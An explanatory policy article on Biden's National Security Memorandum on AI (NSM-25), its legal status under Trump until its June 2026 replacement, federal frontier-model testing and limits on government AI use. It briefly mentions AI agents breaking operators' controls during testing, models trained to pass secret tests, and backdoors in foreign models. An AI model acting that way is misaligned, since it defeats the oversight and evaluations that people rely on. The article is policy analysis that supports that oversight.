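# Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI under the Trump Administration

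## What the memorandum was and why it survived January 2025

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was President Joe Biden's directive to United States agencies on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. Signed on 24 October 2024, it set out how agencies should test the most capable AI models for security risks and govern their own use of AI in defence and intelligence. Donald Trump revoked Biden's broader executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency. He left NSM-25 in place for another 501 days, until the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it on 5 June 2026.

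The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued on 30 October 2023. As the law firm Covington explained after the 2024 election, subsection 4.8 of the order required White House national security officials to draft a memorandum that would guide agencies in adopting AI and address its use by foreign adversaries. The result was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first sentence states that it fulfils subsection 4.8, a link that became important once Trump had revoked the order.

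Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to keep building an international framework for governing the technology. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says officials drew direct inspiration from early strategy papers on nuclear and space technology. It gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms build-up against the Soviet Union.

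Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies, covering a very wide range of subjects. Three departments were to use every legal means to bring foreign AI specialists into the country quickly. Other assignments were meant to speed up permits for data centres and the power lines that feed them. Intelligence agencies were to work out how foreign states might disrupt the AI supply chain, and the committee that screens foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would expose secrets about training AI. The AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, was to arrange voluntary tests of new models before release. The State Department was to write a strategy for international norms.

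The memorandum came with two other documents. A classified annex covered further sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so the public has seen only part of what Biden ordered. A public companion document, the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security", set the rules for the government's own use of AI. According to CSIS, one reason for putting these rules in a separate document was that the Framework had its own updating process and was easier to amend.

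### Orders, memoranda and their legal force

Presidents direct executive agencies through several kinds of signed document. An executive order is a numbered directive that typically instructs executive branch officials on how to run their agencies. A presidential memorandum serves much the same purpose, though some administrations have used that label only for directives of limited duration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). A national security memorandum directs agencies on national security policy. The name of this last type varies by president. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump signs National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs).

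In practice, executive orders and national security directives differ mostly in whether they must be made public. Federal law requires the government to print executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal, but national security directives have no such requirement and can stay secret for decades.

A presidential directive has the same legal force as an executive order. The White House asked the Justice Department about this at the end of the Clinton administration, and Randolph Moss, then acting head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, answered in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). He concluded that legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, not the document's title, and cited a 1945 opinion that had given even a letter from Franklin Roosevelt the force of law. Unless it provides otherwise,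 a directive also outlasts the president who signed it and stays in effect "until subsequent presidential action is taken". As a precedent, Moss pointed to 1977, when government lawyers under Jimmy Carter worried that a proposed rule might conflict with a 1969 memorandum from Richard Nixon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a presidential directive of any form must rest on one of the president's powers, whether from the Constitution or from a statute. Congress can undo a directive that rests on power it delegated, but it may be unable to undo one that rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The sitting president could withdraw NSM-25 at any time with a signature, without anyone's consent.

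Courts had little to do with the memorandum's survival, because its closing provisions include the standard clause that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. A company or a civil liberties group could not sue an agency merely for ignoring NSM-25. Agencies answered to the president for following it.

### Why the first revocations left it alone

On his first day, Trump revoked some of Biden's presidential memoranda as well as executive orders, which rules out the common explanation that NSM-25 survived because it was not an executive order. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on 20 January, revoked 78 of Biden's actions: 67 executive orders, including Executive Order 14110, and 11 presidential memoranda, on subjects from Arctic drilling to the line of succession at small agencies. One of the 11 memoranda, which Biden had issued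 six days earlier, revoked NSPM-5, a national security directive on Cuba from Trump's first term.

So a document's form did not keep it off the list, but the list included none of Biden's national security memoranda. Section 3(c) of the same order instead told the National Security Advisor to begin "a complete and thorough review" of every one issued since 20 January 2021, looking for harm to national security, domestic resilience and American values. The Advisor had 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to recommend which ones Trump should rescind. The review covered NSM-25 because of its date, along with memoranda that had nothing to do with AI.

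The memorandum was also vulnerable because of its link to the revoked order. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148 told the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House policy bodies, to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked actions. That review easily covers the memorandum, which was written to satisfy subsection 4.8 of the revoked order. The two officials were to take steps to rescind, replace or amend the measures they reviewed where appropriate, and to send Trump a list of further Biden directives to rescind, again within 45 days.

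Three days later, Trump ordered a review that covered only AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) told the science adviser, the new special adviser for AI and crypto, and the National Security Advisor to examine all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Executive Order 14110 and look for anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. NSM-25 was plainly within the scope of this review too. But the order told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind the "agency actions" that the review identified, and a memorandum signed by a president is not an agency action. Agency heads could therefore rewrite the internal rules they had issued under NSM-25, but could not repeal the memorandum itself. The only documents the order singled out by number for revision, within 60 days, were two White House budget office memoranda on how ordinary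 agencies use and buy AI.

These reviews also show that NSM-25 did not automatically lapse when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for it. If everything done under that order had lapsed on 20 January, there would have been nothing left to review. Trump's orders treated actions taken under the revoked order as in effect until someone acted against them, which matches the Justice Department's view from 2000.

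On 14 March 2025, eight days after the 45-day deadlines, Trump revoked 18 more Biden directives in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), where he recalled having asked for lists of further directives to rescind. Two of the 18 were national security memoranda: NSM-3, on the foreign policy and national security workforce, and NSM-18, on conventional arms sales. The order did not revoke NSM-25.

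That omission is weak evidence that the White House approved of NSM-25. Biden issued 25 national security memoranda, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. If Trump revoked two of them in March, he passed over most of them. The National Security Advisor's recommendations are not public. Trump may have received advice to keep NSM-25, or to replace it later, or no advice on it.

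The administration appears to have made no official public statement in 2025 or the early months of 2026 on whether NSM-25 still applied. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*, a news story on the order of 23 January, reported that the White House had not responded to a reporter's question about its position on the memorandum.

Other sources from 2025 offer only a little evidence about NSM-25's status. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the AI requirements then binding on federal agencies. It draws on five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents, and NSM-25 is not among them. But GAO was collecting requirements with government-wide reach, so the omission of a national security directive does not establish whether it was still in force. EPIC described NSM-25 in October 2025 without noting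 any rescission. It also listed eight NSPMs from Trump's second term. Seven were public, and none of those dealt with AI policy. The White House had kept the other, NSPM-6, secret.

That secret directive leaves a small doubt, since a president could in principle have shelved NSM-25 in secret. The wording of Trump's June 2026 memorandum makes this unlikely. It says, in the present tense, that it "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25, and there would have been little point in rescinding a document that was no longer in force. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 "outdated" and criticized its "ideological mandates".

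The simplest explanation is therefore procedural. Trump's staff put all the national security memoranda through a slower process than the headline revocations, and the first public round of that process repealed two memoranda but left NSM-25 in place. Its content may have helped, since much of it was about adopting AI quickly and beating foreign competitors, aims that Trump shared. However, nobody in the administration is on record as giving that reason, and the language of the 2026 fact sheet suggests that they did not keep the memorandum because they liked it.

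### What "in force" meant

NSM-25 remained a valid presidential instruction after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Agencies still had a duty to carry it out, but they now owed that duty to Trump, who had not written it and whose White House would not discuss it. Shaw had pointed out before the inauguration that Trump could informally tell the heads of national security agencies to stop or change their work on parts of the memorandum. Such an instruction would leave no public trace, so the memorandum's legal status in these months is a poor guide to what agencies were doing.

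NSM-25 also relied in places on Executive Order 14110, which no longer had effect. The memorandum allowed for change in several places. The Framework was to go through the existing National Security Council process "or any successor process", and to match the budget office's AI rules for ordinary agencies "and any successor OMB policies". But the memorandum made no such provision for definitions, and it took its basic vocabulary from section 3 of the order. It does not define "dual-use foundation model", for example, the term that marked out which models the AI Safety Institute's guidance should cover. An agency lawyer could sensibly have read the old definitions as they stood when Biden signed, so this was awkward rather than fatal. Other references were harder to save. For example, a new committee on AI talent was supposed to send a member to a task force that the order had set up.

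Biden was in office for 88 days after signing NSM-25. The memorandum set eleven different deadlines, counted from the date of signature, and only two of them fell before Trump's inauguration.

| Deadline | Date | Examples of what was due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | A working group on how defence and intelligence agencies buy AI |
| 45 days | 8 December 2024 | A coordination group of chief AI officers from eleven agencies |
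| *Day 88* | *20 January 2025* | *Trump takes office* |
| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | A review of intelligence priorities; a meeting on faster visas; the AI talent committee |
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | The State Department's strategy on international norms |
| 150 days | 23 March 2025 | Minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Each department's own rules for AI in those systems; first voluntary model tests |
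| 210 days | 22 May 2025 | Recommendations for changing the procurement rules |
| 240 days | 21 June 2025 | Work on using AI to improve biosafety and biosecurity |
| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | First progress reports to the president |
| 365 days | 24 October 2025 | A joint report on how well agencies' AI systems work together |
| 540 days | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

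The two early tasks amounted to setting up groups of officials. Nearly all the substantive tasks came due under Trump, beginning on his third day in office. Every first deadline in NSM-25 passed while the memorandum was formally in force, the last of them seven weeks before the rescission. Outsiders had little means of checking the results, because the progress reports were to go to the president through the National Security Advisor and NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish them.

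### What forecasters expected

After the 2024 election, the law firm Covington thought the memorandum could be rescinded, replaced or left in place. It saw grounds for some continuity because Trump had signed AI orders in his first term, including one in 2020 on principles for agencies' use of AI.

Shaw expected the provisions on bias and discrimination to go first, and noted that Trump could cut them without affecting the rest. He thought the testing provisions might last because they imposed no duties on companies. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, had imposed reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law giving presidents powers over industry. Efforts against foreign espionage seemed safe to him, but he was unsure about skilled immigration, which Trump's advisers were fighting over in public.

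The administration made no such selective edits to the memorandum, which kept "discrimination and bias" on its list of risks for agency heads to manage for as long as it was in force. Trump targeted what he saw as ideology in AI in a separate July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", but GAO recorded that he told the budget office to make exceptions where appropriate for language models in national security systems.

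Shaw had also mentioned in passing that the new administration might find it easier to repeal the entire memorandum and replace provisions as needed than to choose individual provisions to remove. Trump did so 17 months after Shaw wrote.

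## Who was to test frontier models, and what became of the testing

Subsection 3.3 of the White House memorandum placed duties on agencies, not companies. A developer could refuse to let the government test a frontier AI model (a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance). It could also agree to a test, learn that the model was dangerous and release it anyway. The AI Safety Institute's first assignment, to test two models before release, was "subject to private sector cooperation".

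### What subsection 3.3 ordered

The subsection mostly concerns danger to the public, such as whether a model could help someone break into a water utility or make a nerve agent. Whether a model is fit for an agency to buy is a separate question, and subsection 3.3(d) let every agency run its own tests before a purchase. It also left the agency that wanted a model, rather than the AI Safety Institute (AISI), to judge it for the government's own national security uses.

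Biden made AISI the government's main contact with developers for testing whether models endanger the public, before and after release. AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was to lead unclassified testing for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to act without human direction. These tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. Biden assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

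In unclassified tests, testers can ask a model about weapons but cannot check its answers against secret weapons data. Biden therefore also ordered classified evaluations, in which security agencies would use secret threat information or restricted nuclear data. The AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, was to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

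The memorandum gave more detailed instructions to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA was to "seek to develop" facilities for classified and unclassified tests of nuclear and radiological risk. The facilities needed automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers (experts who probe a model for dangerous behaviour) and legal arrangements for bringing in a company's model quickly. Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to complete a first evaluation. It was to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make it more capable.

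Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. Biden asked the Energy and Homeland Security departments and AISI for a roadmap, and told the Energy Department to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to propose safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. Such a mistake is possible because an experiment on whether AI can help design a pathogen may look much like an attempt to design one.

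Any agency that ran or paid for AI safety tests had to share the findings with AISI within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would normally be the one to tell the developer.

### What agencies did by the deadlines

Most of the results of this work were to go to officials rather than the public.

| Deadline | Task | Who was to receive the result |
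|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA develops classified cyber tests; NNSA seeks to develop nuclear and radiological tests | AISI, within 30 days of each evaluation |
| 22 April 2025 | AISI pursues tests of at least two models before release | The National Security Advisor, other agencies and the developer |
| 22 April 2025 | AISI issues guidance on testing models and managing their risks | AI developers |
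| 22 April 2025 | AISI develops or recommends benchmarks for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning | No particular recipient |
| 22 April 2025 | NNSA completes first evaluations of a frontier model | AISI, then the president in a yearly assessment |
| 22 May 2025 | Three agencies write the chemical and biological roadmap | The National Security Advisor |
| 21 July 2025 | The Energy Department sets up its chemical and biological pilot | No particular recipient |
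| 21 July 2025 | AISI and the Energy Department make their first reports | The president, through the National Security Advisor |

The best public evidence concerns AISI, which published two joint pre-deployment tests with the British AI Safety Institute in late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Biden had asked for tests of two models, but on a strict count only the o1 test qualifies, because Anthropic had released its model two days before he signed NSM-25. AISI may have run other tests without announcing them.

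AISI partly delivered the guidance. In January 2025, ahead of the April deadline, it released a second public draft of its guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. But a draft for comment meets the memorandum's requirement to issue guidance only if that requirement is read loosely.

NNSA was working with at least one developer, Anthropic, which had let it probe Claude models for nuclear risks since 2024, before NSM-25 was issued. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter, built with NNSA, to detect worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Their working relationship therefore survived the change of president, but this does not show that NNSA could evaluate a new model within 30 days.

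It is harder to tell whether the NSA met its deadline of 21 February 2025, because it could have built a classified testing capability without announcing it. In June 2026 Trump ordered the NSA and two departments to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills, and the order doesn't mention an existing one. That might be because the NSA had not built what Biden wanted, or because the drafters saw no need to describe secret work.

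Officials could also have delivered the roadmap and all the reports to the president on time without the public knowing, so a lack of published copies is not evidence that agencies ignored the assignments.

### How AISI became CAISI

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed the memorandum, AISI set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). AISI chaired it, with members from the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Homeland Security Department and the National Institutes of Health. The agencies in subsection 3.3 could use the taskforce to plan tests together. It continued after AISI was renamed, and was still evaluating models in May 2026.

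In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST later wrote that he had charged it with developing guidelines "to measure and improve the security of AI systems" and helping industry develop voluntary standards. In his announcement, Lutnick criticized regulation imposed in the name of national security, but much of the role he described for CAISI resembled the one in NSM-25. CAISI would remain industry's main contact for testing and would lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

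The main changes were peripheral. Lutnick did not mention discrimination or civil rights, and he did not include autonomy among his examples. He added the assessment of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors. A Commerce Secretary cannot repeal a president's memorandum, so CAISI spent the next year with two overlapping sets of instructions. Its staff had good reason to follow Lutnick's, since he was their boss.

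Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies expert in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It also called for CAISI and the security agencies to build and update such tests, and for the government to recruit leading AI researchers. Unlike NSM-25, the plan set no deadlines for this work and required no yearly report to the president.

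CAISI kept testing models. It evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later two from Z.ai, another Chinese company. These evaluations are limited evidence of continuity because V4 Pro and the Z.ai models have downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so CAISI could test them without the developers' permission, and any findings came too late to affect their release.

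Testing models before release depends on agreements with companies. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they cover joint research and testing before and after release. It adds that they build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that CAISI had continued its evaluations, though many had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

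CAISI was less secure than its list of partners suggests. Axios reported that its director, Chris Fall, took over after his predecessor, Collin Burns, was reportedly forced out after four days. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who was sponsoring a bill to put CAISI into law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year. That March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: adoption, competition with China, secure deployment, international influence and protection from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities was not a separate focus area, though it could fit under some of the five.

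### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026 the release of Anthropic's Mythos model exposed gaps in these arrangements. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a taskforce, and finance officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and similar systems, still had no access to the model.

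Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed three days before rescinding NSM-25. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build two things.

The first was a secret process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, White House officials and others. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role in the design of the process, and the order does not name it among those the director must consult on individual models.

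The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners get early access so that they can, for example, fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the model reaches the public. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), often described them as a period before public release.

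*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a rejected May draft allowed 90 days for that period, while some in industry wanted 14. It also reports that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to be consulted.

The order says that none of this should be read as a licensing system, and Trump may have lacked the authority to create one. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, the security executive Collin Hogue-Spears argued that existing national security laws offer "no obvious basis for compelled model submission", so mandatory review would need Congress. The Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers, but requiring them to hand over models would go further.

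Semafor cited a White House official as saying that the framework was ready on time. On 3 August, Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) quoted an official confirming that the cyber tests were final. The White House briefed companies the next day but did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September.

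The secrecy makes the system hard to assess, and the NSA's double role makes it harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessment would add time, but the centres already have secure facilities and government contracts. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but much less reason to keep the rules on who gets early access secret.

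### One developer under both systems

Suppose a company is about to release a model that is very good at finding software flaws and at planning biology experiments.

Under NSM-25, testing of a frontier model would start with AISI, or CAISI after June 2025. If the company agreed, AISI would test the model's cyber and biology skills without using classified information. The NSA could then run a classified cyber test and share its findings with AISI. A classified biology test would depend on whether the Energy Department had its pilot running. AISI would tell the company about any serious danger and suggest ways to reduce it, but the company could release the model regardless of the results. The National Security Advisor would also receive the results.

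In December 2026 the company could have two separate conversations with the government about the model, both voluntary. For the hacking skills, it could use the secret framework to ask whether the model is covered, and the NSA's director would decide. If the model were covered, the company could give the government access to it for up to 30 days, then agree on trusted partners, then release it more widely. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the biology skills would not count towards that decision. The company would discuss those with CAISI, if it had an agreement with CAISI or wanted one.

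The new system is more developed for cyber risk, where it has a threshold and a set period for access. For biological risk, a company can still go to CAISI, but the presidential instructions to build classified tests are no longer in effect.

### Did testing move in-house?

Section 5(f) of the White House text of Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the NSA's director (acting for the Secretary of War) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. White House officials were to review the methods before any publication. The Commerce Secretary is not among the memorandum's 15 addressees, so it can give the impression that the security agencies took testing away from Commerce.

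But section 5(f) is in a part of the memorandum about the government's own adoption of AI. It most naturally covers whether a system is reliable enough for military and intelligence use. Subsection 3.3(d) of NSM-25 had already excluded AISI from that work, so CAISI lost no responsibility on this point.

CAISI lost more from the rescission itself, which ended its presidential designation as the main contact for developers, its right to receive other agencies' test results within 30 days, and its yearly report to the president. NSPM-11 also told the NSA and others to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. A developer can now arrange testing with the NSA without going through Commerce.

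Even so, CAISI has kept testing, because its work never rested on NSM-25 alone and it still has Lutnick's instructions, the Action Plan and its agreements with companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought that assessments under the June order might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, and Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror tests already under way. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was still deciding in mid-August what NIST and CISA would do.

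The view that testing is done in-house is therefore about right for cyber capabilities, where the NSA now makes the decision that matters, but wrong for testing in general. CAISI's position is weak in that a Commerce Secretary could end its role with another announcement, and companies could let their agreements lapse.

By the autumn CAISI had changed its name again, after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the NSA's AI Security Center is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October the two centers and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026), voluntary advice on what to do when an AI agent breaks its operator's controls during training or testing. Subsection 3.3, which Trump had rescinded four months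 earlier, had called for this kind of cooperation.

On 24 November CAISI asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The first item on the list of guidance that Biden had wanted from AISI by April 2025 was similar: how to measure whether a model could help people to develop biological and chemical weapons.

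## Which government uses of AI the Framework banned or restricted

Subsection 4.2 of NSM-25 covered what the government's own soldiers, intelligence analysts and border officials could do with AI. Biden left the details to the memorandum's public companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The Framework had to name banned uses and "high-impact" uses that needed safeguards, and to let agencies waive those safeguards. It also had to stay as close as feasible to the rules for ordinary agencies, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had set out in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10.

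### Agencies and systems covered

The Framework applied to AI that formed part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military or similar work. One agency could therefore be subject to two sets of rules. The Defense Department's targeting software, for example, came under the Framework, while its payroll software came under M-24-10. The Director of National Intelligence and the heads of seven departments (State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security) had to issue their own guidance consistent with the Framework, as did the head of any other agency with AI in a national security system.

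NSM-25's definition of "covered agencies" left out the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. Agencies also did not have to follow the rules when doing basic research or trying out a product before buying it. The Framework pointed to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

In its summary of public comments on the draft of M-24-10, OMB (2024) had already recorded a concern about this boundary. Agencies could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose, and so shield AI used in policing or immigration from the memo's rules. The Framework partly met that concern by placing exempted systems under a second set of rules, but those rules were looser and much less public.

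### Prohibited uses

The Framework barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights, such as free speech and assembly
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion
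- detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason such as supporting the health of consenting government staff
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or political identity from biometric data alone (measurements of the body, such as face scans)
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff who are responsible for the estimates
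- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or admission to the country, including asylum
- circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of that fact
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The list is less strict than its title suggests. Two items forbid only what was already unlawful. Three allow the activity if a condition is met. Reading emotions requires a good reason, casualty estimates require testing and oversight, and AI-written reports require a warning label. Another two are limited by the word "solely". Only the immigration and nuclear items are close to complete bans, and even those let AI contribute to the decision.

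### High-impact uses and the "principal basis" test

A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create or worsen significant risks. The risks could be to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The Framework also presumed that AI was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

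- tracking or identifying people in real time, solely from biometrics, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry to the country or constitutional rights
- determining a person's immigration status or admission
- anything in Appendix I of M-24-10, if it happened in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration
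- designing, testing, managing or dismantling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or systems that someone might unintentionally turn into a weapon
- deploying malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behaviour, uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure
- using AI as the only means of producing and circulating finished intelligence analysis

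Appendix I greatly expanded the fourth item, adding uses such as control of dams and power grids, physical force, police monitoring of social media and biometric identification in public places.

The phrase "principal basis" came from M-24-10. The Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) noted that OMB had added it to the final version, which made the category narrower than in the draft. Trump's budget director kept the phrase in the memo that replaced M-24-10, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A footnote in that memo explained that AI could be part of a sensitive decision process without being high-impact if its output was not a principal basis for the decision. A program that translates intercepted messages might be an example, if an analyst then weighs the translations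 against other evidence.

Human sign-off did not by itself take a system out of the category. The wording was "a principal basis," so a decision could have several. The threshold was lower for the listed activities, where significant influence was enough. But that influence only created a presumption that the system belonged in the category, and the Framework set out no procedure for an agency to rebut it.

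A separate category protected service members, civilian government employees and people with a government job offer. It applied when AI output was "a significant basis" for a decision with serious effects on one of them. The listed examples were hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, and assessments of job performance or of physical or mental health.

Department heads could add to any of these lists and had to publish their unclassified additions. The Framework gave them no power to remove items.

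### The minimum safeguards

From 22 April 2025, agencies had to follow minimum practices before using new or existing high-impact AI. The first was a written assessment of the system's purpose and expected benefit, why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and how the system might fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

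The assessment also covered data quality. Officials had to document where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, whether the data covered the range of situations in which the system would be used, and how they would measure and limit errors. An agency that could not see a commercial model's training data had to get a sufficient description of the data from the supplier.

Agencies then had to test the system in realistic conditions and, "to the extent practicable", have it evaluated by someone who had not helped develop it. They had to look for causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, for instance by checking whether the system was less accurate for some demographic groups. Operators needed training in the system's limits and likely failures. Agencies also had to make clear who was accountable for decisions, and to counter automation bias, which OMB had defined as the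 tendency to give too much weight to a machine's suggestions and ignore contrary information.

Once a system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring it, review it periodically and deal with new risks. Senior leaders had to approve especially risky uses, including those that might damage the country's reputation or foreign relations.

The Framework gave government personnel extra protection. Agencies were to consult the workforce and, where appropriate, seek consent. They had to tell personnel when AI had informed a decision against them, such as the loss of access to classified information, and to offer human review where practicable. The Framework did not require this notice for members of the public.

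### Waivers and internal checks

Each agency needed a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board by 23 December 2024. The officer promoted AI, managed its risks, and normally chaired the board, whose members included senior officials for law, privacy, cybersecurity and budgets.

This officer could waive any minimum practice for a particular system if following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Each waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to make the decision personally, consult civil liberties staff or other relevant officials, put the reasons in writing, and tell the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. The officer could not use this power to waive a prohibition.

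Agencies also had to send the National Security Advisor a yearly list of their high-impact uses, including those under waivers, with the benefits and risks of each. The public would get only an annual count of total and active waivers.

The Framework required agencies to update their whistleblower protections so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety. Reports were to go to internal oversight officials, who were to accept anonymous complaints "when appropriate". The protections applied to all personnel who use AI for national security work. The Framework did not mention those who build it, although subsection 4.2 had called for protections that covered development too.

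### Three hard cases

The Framework prohibits tracking people solely for exercising their rights. For example, an agency may not use a language model to summarise the phone location data of people who attended a protest if the protest is its only reason for interest in them. This applies even if the agency bought the data legally, because the clause, unlike the next two, does not contain the word "unlawfully".

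But if the agency had another reason, such as a tip about planned violence or suspected foreign funding, it could argue that it was not tracking people "solely" for protesting. The use might then be high-impact, since Appendix I includes monitoring people's physical location, though only "in law enforcement contexts". That would clearly cover an FBI investigation, but a military intelligence unit could say that its work was not law enforcement. The general definition of high-impact use would still apply, and the unit would have to decide whether the summary was a principal basis for any decision or just background reading.

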